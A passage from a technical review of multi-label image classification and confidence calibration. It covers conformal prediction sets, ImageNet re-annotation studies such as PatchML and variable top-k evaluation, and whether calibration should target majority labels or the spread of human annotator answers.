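The method can also mistake classes that CLIP confuses for classes that occur together. It estimates co-occurrence by multiplying the softmax probabilities of two classes in each image and adding up the products. Suppose 10% of the photographs show both a desk and a monitor, and CLIP gives the two classes 0.6 and 0.4 in those photographs and 0 in all the others. The estimated ratio in the correction is 10, which is right. If those photographs instead show one half-hidden object with the same probabilities, the estimate is still 10, although the two classes never occur together and the ratio should be 0. This evidently does not always happen. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the correction lowers the scores of squash and badminton rackets in a picture of tennis. Estimating the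 ratios from a few thousand fully labelled images would avoid the problem.

### Conformal prediction sets

Instead of changing the probabilities, a classifier can output a set of classes. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that they contain the correct label at a specified rate, such as 90%. A common version works with any trained network:

1. Take labelled examples that played no part in training, say 99 of them.
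2. For each, compute 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label.
3. Sort these values and take the 90th smallest.
4. For a new example, include every class for which 1 minus its probability is no larger than this value.

If the 90th value is 0.7, the set contains every class with probability at least 0.3. The guarantee holds on average over examples, provided new examples come from the same source as the 99. The network's probabilities don't need to be calibrated, though poor ones lead to larger sets.

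With softmax outputs of 0.6 and 0.4, the set is "desk, monitor" for both the photograph of the two objects and the one of the half-hidden object. The guarantee concerns a single label, so the set means "one of these" even for the first photograph, which contains both. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) explicitly assumes that each example belongs to one class. Its classifiers give several plausible labels to an ambiguous example and are designed to include no more labels than necessary.

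A smaller prediction set is more informative when an object is ambiguous, but it is the wrong aim when classes co-occur. If the network's probabilities for the desk and monitor change to 0.88 and 0.12, the set shrinks to "desk". It still counts as correct whenever the recorded label is "desk", even though it omits the clearly visible monitor.

Conformal methods can handle examples with several correct classes if the calibration examples are labeled with all of them. *Conformal Rule-Based Multi-label Classification* (Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and Loza Mencia, 2020), for example, combines conformal prediction with if-then rules for such tasks. The simplest approach is to treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question. A 90% guarantee for each of three classes then ensures only that all three answers are right at least 70% of the time, because the errors may fall on different examples. A stronger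 guarantee for all the answers together requires either a stricter level for each class or a method that scores whole sets of labels.

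## Do single-label models already recognise the other objects?

New labels and outputs are worthwhile only if they provide something an ordinary network lacks. For the photograph of a desk and a monitor, logits of 8, 6 and 0 give "desk" a probability of 0.88, "monitor" 0.12 and "zebra" 0.0003. Although "desk" gets most of the probability, both visible objects rank above the absent one. If networks trained by maximum likelihood on single labels reliably rank objects this way, the problem lies in how people read the scores, and a new training objective would help less.

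Single-label models may rank the other objects well. The best softmax output matches the proportions of the labels, so a class that annotators sometimes choose should get some probability. Yun and colleagues relied on this when they relabelled ImageNet. Their labelling network had learned ImageNet's classes from single labels, yet its lower-ranked classes helped train a better network.

### How many ImageNet photographs have several labels

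Estimates of the share of ImageNet validation images with more than one label range from 16% to 38%, depending on the images and on what counts as a second label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* used six networks to propose labels. If all six agreed with the original label, it was kept without a human check. Five people judged the proposals for each of the other 24,889 images. The paper reports that about 29% of the re-annotated images contain several objects or a class with a synonym, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", but that figure seems to describe only the images people checked. Of all 46,837 images that ended up with a label, 7,443 (16%) have more than one.

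Annotators for *From ImageNet to Image Classification* had to choose one label per distinct object, which excludes synonyms. Two newer efforts searched more thoroughly for additional objects. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) re-annotated 625 classes, leaving out most wild animals. Volkov and colleagues later covered all 1,000 classes.

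| Re-annotation | Images | Share with several labels |
|---|---|---|
| *Are we done with ImageNet?* | 46,837 | 16% |
| *From ImageNet to Image Classification* | 10,000 | 22% |
| Kisel and colleagues | 31,250 | 38% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 33% |

Some of the labels in the last row describe the same object, such as "cardigan" and "wool" for a woollen cardigan. But about 95% of the images with several labels have at least two separately marked objects with different labels.

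### The unbiased oracle test

When an image has several correct labels, a network's top prediction can match the recorded one more often than a random choice among them would. To measure this, *Are we done with ImageNet?* compares real networks with an "unbiased oracle", an imaginary classifier that has the full list of correct labels for each image and picks one at random. If a photograph has four correct labels, the oracle matches the recorded label 25% of the time. No classifier could do better on average if the recorded label were also a random choice among the correct ones.

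The table shows the percentage of images in each class for which the prediction matches the recorded label. VGG16 dates from 2014, and Noisy Student was among the most accurate networks in 2020.

| Class | Oracle | VGG16 | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 29.9 | 60.0 | 71.1 |
| Convertible | 73.0 | 78.6 | 97.6 |
| Cucumber | 74.2 | 70.5 | 93.2 |
| Swing | 87.5 | 72.0 | 100.0 |

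The best networks beat the oracle across the whole range of 253 classes that often share an image with another class. Beating it on one class would prove little, because a network could do that by answering "desktop computer" for every office scene, but it would then do badly on "monitor". The result across the whole range shows that the recorded label is not a random choice and that these networks have learned some of what determines it.

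That could be harmless if the label usually names the most prominent object. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* tested this on the 650 images for which most annotators chose a main object other than the labelled one. The networks still matched the label much more often than a random choice among the objects would. For example, photographs labelled "pickelhaube" (a spiked helmet) often show a military uniform too, but photographs labelled "military uniform" seldom show the helmet. A network can therefore match the label by predicting "pickelhaube" whenever the helmet is visible, even if the uniform fills most of the picture.

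Maximum likelihood training encourages this. If 90% of the photographs showing both items are labelled "pickelhaube" and 10% "military uniform", the best softmax output is 0.9 and 0.1. The top prediction then matches the label 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the oracle. But the uniform still ranks second, and would lose that place only if annotators never named it. The oracle test therefore shows that labelling habits influence the top prediction, but not whether the network recognises the other objects.

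Results on the newest labels also suggest that networks trained on ImageNet learn to reproduce its original labels, even when they are wrong. Volkov and colleagues tested EVA-02, a very accurate network of this kind, on images with several labels. Its top prediction was correct for 96.7% of the images whose original label was among the correct ones, but for only 29.8% of the others. For Qwen3-VL, a general model that takes images and text, the figures were 82.3% and 44.1%. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because the images with wrong original labels are difficult and a network that reproduces those labels now counts as wrong. Still, EVA-02 was well ahead of Qwen3-VL on the first group of images and well behind it on the second.

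### Taking as many predictions as there are labels

To find out about the lower-ranked classes, one has to look beyond the top prediction. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, did this for 315 networks, including the 100 most accurate in a large public library. Their method, variable top-k evaluation, has three steps:

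1. Count the correct labels for an image and call the number k.
2. Take the k classes with the highest softmax probabilities.
3. Compare these k classes with the k correct labels.

Temperature scaling would make no difference here because it leaves the order of the classes unchanged. The evaluation averages the results separately for images with one label, two labels and so on, and then across these groups, so that the many single-label images don't dominate.

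Anzaku and colleagues wanted to explain why every network is less accurate on ImageNetV2, a newer test set, than on the ImageNet validation set it was built to resemble. The makers of ImageNetV2 had followed the original procedure closely. By the labels that Anzaku's team used, 48% of ImageNetV2 images have several correct labels, compared with 16% in the original set. A test that accepts only one label would therefore penalise networks more often on ImageNetV2.

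| How predictions count | Drop on ImageNetV2, in percentage points | Networks with a drop below 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Top prediction must match the single label | 6 to 14 | none |
| Top prediction may match any correct label | 0 to 11 | 78 |
| Top k predictions compared with all k labels | 0 to 6 | 4 |

Anzaku and colleagues conclude that the networks do about as well on ImageNetV2 as on the original, or even better, but their results don't fully support this. For images with the same number of labels, the median network usually still had a lower top-k score on ImageNetV2. The labels for the two test sets also came from different annotation projects. In the more thorough labels of Volkov and colleagues, 33% of the original set's images have multiple labels, so much of the contrast between 16% and 48% may come from the annotators. A smaller drop is also weak evidence that networks recognise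 several objects well, because both scores could be low.

### PatchML: objects without their usual surroundings

In an ordinary photograph, a model might rank "monitor" highly because the photograph shows a desk. Anzaku and colleagues built PatchML, a set of artificial images, to remove such clues. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, picked 2, 3, 4, 6 or 9 at random, and placed them in separate cells on a black background, so a shark might appear beside a hair dryer and a bridge. They made five versions of the set with different random choices, each with about 26,800 images of two objects and 5,700 of nine.

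The networks still ranked many of the correct classes near the top. In several of the published nine-object examples, the best network's top nine predictions were exactly the nine objects, and in others it missed one. Results varied widely between networks, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was a poor guide to them:

| Network | PatchML score | PatchML rank | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet rank |
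|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-Large | 74.5 | 1 | 88.5% | 14 |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 71.5 | 2 | 88.8% | 8 |
| VOLO-D5 | 70.3 | 3 | 87.1% | 56 |
| CaiT-M48 | 67.1 | 10 | 86.3% | 81 |

The meaning of a score of 74.5 is not entirely clear. The printed formula averages over all 1,000 classes, so a network that named nine wrong classes for nine objects would be wrong about only 18 classes and would score 98.2%. The formula therefore cannot have produced these results. Anzaku and colleagues describe the measure as an extension of "example-based accuracy", which normally means the number of classes in both the predicted and correct lists divided by the number in either list. On that reading, a score of 74.5 corresponds to finding roughly 85% of the objects. If the score is the share of objects found, the network found 74.5% of them. Either result would be far above chance with 1,000 classes.

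PatchML is good evidence that a softmax network can respond to several unrelated objects at once, but weaker evidence that single labels are enough to teach this. VOLO learned from machine-made labels for each part of an image, and CaiT learned partly from another network's predictions. EVA learned to reproduce features from CLIP, which was trained on images and captions. Anzaku and colleagues point out that the ten best networks all had training signals richer than one label per image. They looked for these causes only after seeing the ranking and did not vary them in an experiment, but the pattern favours improving the training signals over leaving training as it is.

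CutMix, a common training technique, may also have helped. It pastes part of one picture into another and splits the target between their labels, so a network that used it has already been trained on something like a two-object PatchML image. The comparison does not separate networks that used CutMix from those that did not.

PatchML also probably contains few of the objects that annotators overlook. The image counts imply a pool of about 53,600 cut-outs from 50,000 photographs, or little more than one per photograph, so most cut-outs are likely to show the object that the original label names. Recognising nine such objects side by side is a different task from noticing an overlooked object, such as a coffee mug on a desk.

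### Overlooked objects in the newest labels

Volkov and colleagues marked the position of each object they labelled, including secondary ones, which allows a more direct test. They cut out all 96,051 marked objects and had networks classify each one separately. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is estimated by subtracting the results for the largest object in each image from the results for all objects.

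| Network | Whole image, any correct label | Largest object | All objects | Other objects (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4 | 80.6 | 58.0 | 34 |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | 88.3 | 79.6 | 63.7 | 47 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.0 | 82.2 | 71.4 | 60 |

EVA-02, a successor of the network that came first on PatchML, recognised only about a third of the secondary objects, even when no other object could take the top rank. SigLIP 2, which was trained on images and their captions, recognised about 60%, although it is slightly less accurate on whole images. If a network cannot identify an object shown on its own, reinterpreting its scores for the whole photograph may not help much.

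However, tight cut-outs are a hard test because they remove the surroundings and many are small. Volkov and colleagues suggest that networks trained on whole ImageNet photographs are poorly adapted to them. A network might rank "coffee mug" higher when the desk is also visible, so these figures could underestimate what it recognises in the full picture.

The same study also tested multimodal chat models, but it scored one answer per image, so the results do not show whether the models recognised the other objects. GPT-5.4, which newer OpenAI models have since replaced, gave a correct answer for 77.2% of the images with several labels, and Qwen3-VL did so for 79.1%. A model that named the desk would get the same score whether or not it had also recognised the monitor.

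### Knowing how many labels to expect

Variable top-k evaluation uses the number of objects in each photograph, which would not be available in practice. Suppose two photographs both produce logits of 8, 6 and 0 for "desk", "monitor" and "zebra", but the first shows a desk and a monitor and the second shows only a desk. For the first, k is 2, so the evaluation takes "desk" and "monitor" as the predictions, and both are correct. For the second, k is 1, so it takes only "desk", which is also correct. The network gets a perfect score on both photographs, although its output does not distinguish them.

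Anzaku and colleagues state that the method is a diagnostic tool, not a way to turn these networks into practical multi-label classifiers. A developer would need a cut-off for deciding which objects are present, and softmax probabilities make one hard to set because they sum to 1. At most one class can exceed 0.5. With nine objects present, the lowest-ranked of them can have a probability of at most 0.11, and an absent class can easily exceed that in an unclear photograph of a single object.

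Rajeswar, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-label Iterated Learning for Image Classification with Label Ambiguity*, take the opposite view of single-label training. They argue that it pushes networks towards one prediction and may suppress classes that tend to occur together. One of their measures is the F1 score, which counts both missed labels and wrong additions:

F1 = 2 × correct labels / (2 × correct labels + wrong labels + missed labels)

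For the desk and monitor, answering only "desk" scores 0.67, and answering "desk, monitor, zebra" scores 0.80. The network therefore has to get the number of labels right as well as their order.

Their own method uses sigmoid outputs and alternates between two phases of training. In one, a network learns from the original single labels. In the other, a copy learns from that network's predictions, treating every class with a probability above 0.25 as present. Both phases are short so that neither network fits the single labels too closely. On ImageNet, the method had a higher F1 score than both softmax training and plain sigmoid training, with either 1% or all of the training images. This suggests that a different training procedure can improve the choice of labels even if the softmax ranking is already good.

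### Comparing scores across photographs

Finding all the photographs that contain a monitor requires comparing the score for "monitor" between photographs, and this can fail even when a model ranks the classes correctly within each one. Suppose a photograph with a visible monitor has logits of 8, 6 and 0, where the 6 is for "monitor". The probability of "monitor" is then 0.12. A blurred photograph of a desk alone might have logits of 1, 0.5 and 0, where the 0.5 is for "monitor", which gives it a probability of 0.31. The classes are in the right order in both photographs, but "monitor" scores higher in the one without a monitor.

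The raw logits of 6 and 0.5 would distinguish these two photographs, but softmax training does not guarantee such a difference, because adding the same constant to all of a photograph's logits leaves the softmax loss unchanged. A sigmoid loss constrains the logits' overall level.

Sigmoid fine-tuning by Verelst and colleagues raised mean average precision by 15 points, but the share of images whose top prediction was one of the correct labels hardly changed, from 83.0% to 83.1%.

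Other studies found larger effects on the top prediction. *Are we done with ImageNet?* reports that training a 50-layer network with sigmoids from the start improved the same accuracy measure by 0.5 to 1.1 points over equally long softmax training. Rajeswar and colleagues report a gain of about 4 points for a network of the same depth.

The gain in average precision did not extend to photographs with three or more correct labels. If the softmax network had already recognised all the objects and the only problem had been that its scores were hard to compare, the sigmoid loss should have helped there too. For these photographs, the missing labels are probably a bigger obstacle than the choice of loss.

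## Should confidence match the majority label or the spread of human answers?

Several people may label the same photograph, but developers sometimes keep only the most common answer. If 60% of annotators write "desk" and 40% write "monitor", the dataset records only "desk". The target for the network's confidence in "desk" could then be either how often such predictions match the majority label or the share of annotators who choose "desk".

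Most calibration research, including the usual form of the expected calibration error (ECE), uses the majority label. This makes most sense when each example has one right answer and the dissenting annotators are mistaken. If 30% of people mistake a blurred cat for a dog, it is still a cat, and a network that reliably recognises it need not lower its confidence to 70%. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, accept that questions in school tests may have a single correct answer but argue that everyday language is different, because readers bring different background knowledge to the same sentence. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, defend matching the spread of answers for images too, because people's mistakes show which classes look alike.

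### CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets with many answers per example. CIFAR-10H covers the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are only 32 by 32 pixels. Peterson and colleagues asked 2,571 people to click one of ten class names for each image they saw, and collected 511,400 answers, about 51 per image. People usually agreed, and when *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used these answers to give each image an uncertainty score, more than 80% of the images scored below 0.1.

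Peterson and colleagues trained networks on the full spread of human answers. These networks were about 1 percentage point more accurate on other CIFAR-10 images than networks trained on single labels, and 2 points more accurate on less similar images. But *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) points out that such comparisons mix the effect of using the spread with the effect of correcting labels, because training on annotators' answers also corrects the original label when most of them reject it.

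ChaosNLI is a language dataset in which annotators read a context and a statement and decide whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie and colleagues collected 100 answers for each of 3,113 examples from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI. They chose examples on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed, so ChaosNLI contains far more disagreement than ordinary text would.

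Five annotators can be too few to identify even the majority view. The new answers changed the majority label for 25% of the SNLI examples and 32% of the MNLI examples. In one changed example, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators called the statement correct, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neither".

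### Why majority labels favour a low temperature

A higher temperature means lower confidence. Suppose again that there are two classes and the logits are always 4 and 0. The network's top class matches the majority label for 95% of the calibration examples, but on average only 80% of annotators choose that class. Fitting the temperature to majority labels gives a temperature of 1.36 and a confidence of 0.95. Fitting it to the annotators' answers gives a temperature of 2.89 and a confidence of 0.80. The results differ because majority labels leave out the annotators' disagreement, even when the majority is narrow.

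Linwei Tao and colleagues analyse this effect in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. If the network's top class is the majority label on every example in an ambiguous group, the loss on that group, measured against majority labels, keeps falling as the temperature falls towards zero. Measured against the annotators' answers, the loss is lowest when confidence is about equal to the share of annotators who choose the top class. The network's mistakes on other examples push the temperature fitted to majority labels back up, so it often ends above 1 but still below the value that fits the annotators' answers. It could end above that value if the network often disagrees with the majority, since some annotators would still choose the network's answer.

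Tao and colleagues use an artificial example with three clusters of points. Points in the two outer clusters always get the same label. In the middle cluster, 70% of the labels are class 1 and 30% are class 2, so the majority label is always class 1. They trained a small network on majority labels and corrected its scores with more majority labels. They then measured the ECE against the majority labels and, separately, against labels drawn at random from the true spread.

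| Correction | ECE against majority labels | ECE against the true spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

All three corrections improve the usual measure but worsen the match with the true spread. The fitted temperature of 0.62 raises the network's confidence. A network completely confident in every majority label would overstate the share of class 1 in the middle cluster by 0.3. If the clusters are equally large, this gives an ECE of 10%, and all three corrections come close to that.

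Real data show a similar pattern. After ordinary temperature scaling on CIFAR-10H, the network's confidence in a label differed from the share of annotators who chose it by an average of about 2 percentage points for nearly unanimous images and about 18 for the most disputed ones.

### Fitting the correction to human answers

Tao and colleagues then kept trained networks fixed and changed only the labels used for the correction. The table gives their results for ResNet-50, an image network with 97.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10H, and for RoBERTa-Large, a language model, on ChaosNLI. They measured ECE against labels drawn from the human answers. The Brier score sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all classes, so lower is better.

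| Correction | Fitted to | CIFAR-10H: ECE, Brier | ChaosNLI: ECE, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.97%, 0.120 | 27.79%, 0.650 |
| Temperature | Majority labels | 4.29%, 0.112 | 10.55%, 0.537 |
| Temperature | All human answers | 1.51%, 0.110 | 3.22%, 0.520 |
| Temperature | One human answer per example | 1.45%, 0.111 | 2.82%, 0.519 |
| Temperature | Smoothed majority labels | 1.57%, 0.109 | 4.16%, 0.522 |
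| Dirichlet calibration | Majority labels | 4.46%, 0.114 | 11.55%, 0.535 |
| Dirichlet calibration | All human answers | 1.25%, 0.109 | 2.57%, 0.510 |
| Isotonic regression | All human answers | 0.72%, 0.115 | 2.65%, 0.549 |

On CIFAR-10H, fitting the temperature to human answers instead of majority labels raised it from 2.03 to 3.18 and cut the ECE by about two thirds. More flexible methods did not help when fitted to majority labels. Dirichlet calibration, which has 110 parameters for ten classes, had a slightly higher ECE than a single temperature. A method that predicts a separate temperature for each example did no better, with an ECE of 4.40%.

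Fitting to one randomly chosen answer per image worked as well as fitting to all 51. On average, a random answer gives the same loss as the full spread, and 5,000 images are more than enough to estimate one parameter. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* for a 12-parameter correction on comments graded for cyberbullying. Its Brier score was 0.146 whether they fitted it to one label per comment or to five.

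Training a whole network differs from fitting a temperature because the network can memorise a single answer per example. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that single labels drawn from each image's full set of human answers worked about as well as soft labels. A single temperature cannot memorise labels, so ordinary temperature scaling already has the right target if each recorded label comes from one randomly chosen annotator. The bias appears when developers use the majority vote or discard disputed examples.

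### Correcting without annotator data

Many developers have only majority labels. For them, Tao and colleagues propose a version of label smoothing that takes its strength from the network's own confidence:

1. For each calibration example, subtract the probability of the majority label from 1.
2. Average the results to get e.
3. Move a share e of each label's probability away from the majority class and spread it equally over all the classes.
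4. Fit the temperature to these smoothed labels.

With three classes and an average probability of 0.8 on the majority label, e is 0.2, so the target is 0.87 for the majority class and 0.07 for each of the others.

Across eight combinations of dataset and network, this cut the ECE by 9% to 77% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. But the method doesn't use any information about how much annotators disagree. Two datasets with the same logits and majority labels would get the same temperature, even if annotators were nearly unanimous on one and sharply divided on the other. The method works when the network's uncertainty happens to resemble the annotators' uncertainty. For one network on images of skin lesions, it gave a temperature of 3.98 instead of the 2.68 indicated by the annotations, and the ECE fell only from 17.0% to 15.5%.

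The annotations in the skin-lesion experiments are synthetic. For ISIC 2019, a collection of about 25,000 images of eight skin conditions, Tao and colleagues simulated nine dermatologists per image. They drew the answers from a table of how often doctors confuse each pair of conditions, based partly on published agreement rates. For example, every melanoma, easy or difficult, has a 73% chance of being labeled "melanoma" and a 14% chance of being labeled "mole". On one network, fitting the temperature to these answers cut the ECE from 18.7% to 9.8%. This is evidence that the method can correct for a known pattern of disagreement, but it doesn't show that the method would match real doctors on individual patients.

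### Why the ECE can fall a lot and the Brier score only a little

On CIFAR-10H, the ECE fell from 4.29% to 1.51%, but the Brier score fell only from 0.112 to 0.110. Wisdom Dogah's *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, published a few months later, also finds a small difference for images. Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to human answers, then compared their Brier scores on the remaining human answers. The average gap was 0.003 for three image networks on CIFAR-10H and 0.079 for three language models, each tested on both parts of ChaosNLI. The gap was positive in all nine tests, and isotonic regression gave similar results.

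Most of the contrast within the CIFAR-10H results is arithmetic. The ECE averages the gaps themselves, while the Brier score squares them. Suppose the confidence is too high by d on every example, and the other K − 1 classes are too low by equal amounts. The squared errors then add up to

d² × K/(K − 1)

With ten classes, a gap of 0.0429 adds 0.0020 to the Brier score and a gap of 0.0151 adds 0.0003. The expected improvement is 0.0018, which agrees with the reported 0.002. For RoBERTa on ChaosNLI, the same calculation gives 0.015, compared with a reported 0.017. The ECE and the Brier score therefore measure the same modest correction on different scales.

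Dogah's gap for language is several times larger than that of Tao and colleagues, probably in part because Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different data. Dogah used separate validation data for the ordinary temperature and ChaosNLI, whose examples are unusually contentious, for the other. The gap therefore reflects a change of examples as well as labels. Dogah also reports that the gap on the SNLI examples grew with model size, from 0.045 to 0.053. But accuracy fell from 75% to 53% as the models grew, so size may not be the cause. The order reversed on the MNLI examples, and Dogah treats that result as inconclusive.

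A temperature is also limited in what it can improve. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, splits the Brier score against the annotators' shares into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variation in the human answers

Resolution measures how well the predictions separate examples that people answer differently. The variation is a property of the data and equals 0.247 on Kohli's ChaosNLI test set. The parts add up only approximately because the calculation groups similar predictions. The last column gives the correlation between the entropy of the network's predictions and the entropy of the human answers, which shows whether the network tends to be less certain where people disagree more.

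| Training | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.033 | 0.160 | 0.118 | 0.49 |
| Label smoothing, e = 0.3 | 0.012 | 0.161 | 0.095 | 0.46 |
| Human answers | 0.005 | 0.171 | 0.079 | 0.64 |

Label smoothing removed most of the calibration error but hardly changed the resolution. Temperature scaling has the same weakness because it applies one temperature to every example, and it left the majority-label network's correlation at 0.49. Only training on human answers helped the network learn which examples people disagree on.

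Matching the spread of human answers takes more annotators than fitting a temperature does. With three answers per example, Kohli's networks achieved 81% of the possible improvement in KL divergence from the human answers, but only 51% of the possible improvement in the entropy correlation. Raising the entropy figure to 89% took 20 answers per example.

Kohli's figures also suggest that the Brier scores of Tao and colleagues include disagreement among the annotators. Predicting the same average answer for every ChaosNLI example would score about 0.25 against the share of annotators who chose each label. If the corrected network's score of 0.52 were measured the same way, it would be worse than that of a network that ignored the text. The scores make sense if they compare predictions with individual answers, because the annotators' disagreement then adds a constant that no correction can remove.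 The constant leaves the differences between methods unchanged but makes them look proportionally smaller.

Bisharat and colleagues measured how much each kind of correction contributes, using 9,553 Instagram comments that five annotators had graded for severity. All five annotators agreed on only 4.1% of the comments.

| Step | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Network trained on majority labels | 0.294 |
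| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 |
| More flexible correction fitted to majority labels | 0.164 |
| 12-parameter correction fitted to annotators' shares | 0.144 |
| Same correction, network trained on annotators' shares | 0.137 |

Five answers are a small sample, so even a perfect prediction of how all annotators would answer would score about 0.069. An ordinary temperature achieved half of the possible improvement. Using the annotators' shares added a smaller but clear gain. On two other datasets, one on irony and one on abusive language, a correction fitted to the shares did no better than an ordinary temperature. Human answers are a better target in principle, but a developer with a very overconfident network may get most of the benefit without them.

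### The objection to ECE when people disagree

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue that the usual ECE is the wrong measure for data on which annotators disagree. They imagine a classifier that predicts the exact share of annotators who chose each answer. Its top class is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%. But its average confidence is well below 100% because people disagree, and it would have to misstate those shares to improve its ECE. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, this ideal classifier has an ECE of 25%, worse than the 14% of an ordinary RoBERTa model.

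Expected calibration error (ECE) can exaggerate an improvement. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 14% to 3%, but the average distance between its predicted probabilities and the distribution of human answers, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. There were fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that matched the human answers almost exactly.

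Calibrating confidence to the majority label can move predictions further from the spread of human answers. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), temperature scaling cut the ECE of a Bayesian method from 19.3% to 7.9% but increased the distance between its predictions and the annotators' answers from 0.490 to 0.528. For simpler methods trained on soft labels, one temperature could improve both measures.

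Tao and colleagues say the objection shows that ECE is "ill-defined" when annotators disagree. Baan and colleagues use a weaker term, "theoretically problematic", in their summary. Tao and colleagues keep the ECE but replace the majority label with a random human answer. A confidence of 0.6 is then right if 60% of annotators would give the predicted answer, and the ideal classifier has an expected error of zero. This answers the complaint about the majority label. They also report the Brier score and the cross-entropy, which depend on the probabilities of all the classes.

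The reply does not fully answer the other part of the objection, that calibration should hold for individual examples, because the new ECE still averages over groups and covers only the top class. For example, in the reply's own results on CIFAR-10H, isotonic regression had the lowest ECE of any correction for ResNet-50, 0.72%, but its Brier score of 0.115 was worse than the 0.112 of ordinary temperature scaling. Baan and colleagues would instead compare each prediction with the human answers to that example. This is more informative, but it requires many answers per test example, which few datasets have.

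Both targets can also be wrong when the label is a matter of fact, such as whether a skin lesion is a melanoma, which a biopsy can settle. If 70% of dermatologists say "melanoma" for a certain kind of lesion and biopsies confirm it in 90% of cases, a confidence of 0.9 is more useful to the patient than 0.7. The spread of human answers is the natural target when the aim is to predict people's judgments, as with the severity of an insult, but it is only a stand-in for uncertainty about a fact when there is one to discover.

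### Forced choices mix disagreement with co-occurrence

Even a perfect match with the human answers would not solve the problem of co-occurring classes, because neither CIFAR-10H nor ChaosNLI records whether a person thought two answers were correct. CIFAR-10H's annotators had to click exactly one class, and ChaosNLI's annotators were instructed to choose the best category even if they were unsure.

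In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine this problem for people who rate AI output. They distinguish a forced choice, where a rater picks one option, from a response set, where the rater marks every reasonable option. In their model, a rater's forced choice depends on which options they consider reasonable, whether their attention slips, and how they pick when several options seem right.

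Leaving out slips of attention, the model for a photograph of a desk and a monitor is

share who write "desk" = share who accept only "desk" + c × share who accept both

where c is the probability that someone who accepts both writes "desk". If c is 0.6, very different opinions produce the same answers:

| Accept only "desk" | Accept only "monitor" | Accept both | Forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|
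| 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% "desk", 40% "monitor" |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 60% "desk", 40% "monitor" |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 60% "desk", 40% "monitor" |

In the top row people disagree, while in the bottom row they all agree that both objects are there. Asking each person to mark every correct label would show which row is true, whereas adding more annotators would only measure the 60:40 split more precisely.

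The difference can affect practical decisions. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models rate text for toxicity, then compared ways of choosing the best rater. The usual comparison, which relies on forced choices, selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers.

The confusion is probably small for CIFAR-10H, because most of its images show one main object and people usually agree. It would matter much more for ImageNet, where many photographs contain several labelled objects.

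## How well can confidence be measured and calibrated when several labels are correct?

If annotators mark every correct label instead of choosing one, a network with sigmoid outputs can learn a separate probability for each label. Checking those probabilities takes care because the usual expected calibration error (ECE) covers only one prediction per example. A classifier that sorts news articles into 103 topics makes 103 yes-or-no predictions per article, about 100 of them for topics that clearly do not apply.

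### Why the usual error is too low

Suppose a classifier estimates, for each of 1,000 articles, the probability that it carries a particular label. It assigns 0.9 to 20 articles, half of which carry the label, and 0.01 to the other 980, none of which do.

| Prediction | Articles | Average probability | Share with the label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label applies | 20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Label does not apply | 980 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

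The ECE weights each gap by its share of the predictions, so it is 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.018. This is low even though the classifier is wrong half the time when it assigns the label with a confidence of 0.9. Weighting the two rows equally raises the calibration error to 0.205.

Equal-sized groups do not solve the problem. If we sort the articles by probability and divide them into ten groups of 100, the top group mixes the 20 confident predictions with 80 easy negatives. Its average probability is 0.188, and the share of its articles with the label is 0.10. The other nine groups each have a gap of 0.01, so the ECE is again 0.018.

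Ullah, Schultheis and colleagues (2024), in *Labels in Extremes*, found the same effect on EURLex, a collection of European Union legal documents with thousands of possible labels. One classifier's error was 0.05 when they counted every label and 9.25 when they counted only the five highest-scoring labels for each document. (The figures are evidently percentages, since five gaps cannot add up to 9.25.)

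### Which predictions to group together

Counting only the top few labels keeps the easy negatives from dominating the result, but it doesn't test whether each label is calibrated. Ullah and colleagues show this with two equally common documents. Label A has a true probability of 0.8 for the first document and 0.6 for the second, and the classifier predicts 0.7 for both. Label B has true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and the classifier predicts both exactly. Both labels are calibrated, since A's true probabilities average 0.7. But if the classifier reports only its top label, it reports A for the second document with a confidence of 0.7, and A is correct only 60% of the time for that document.

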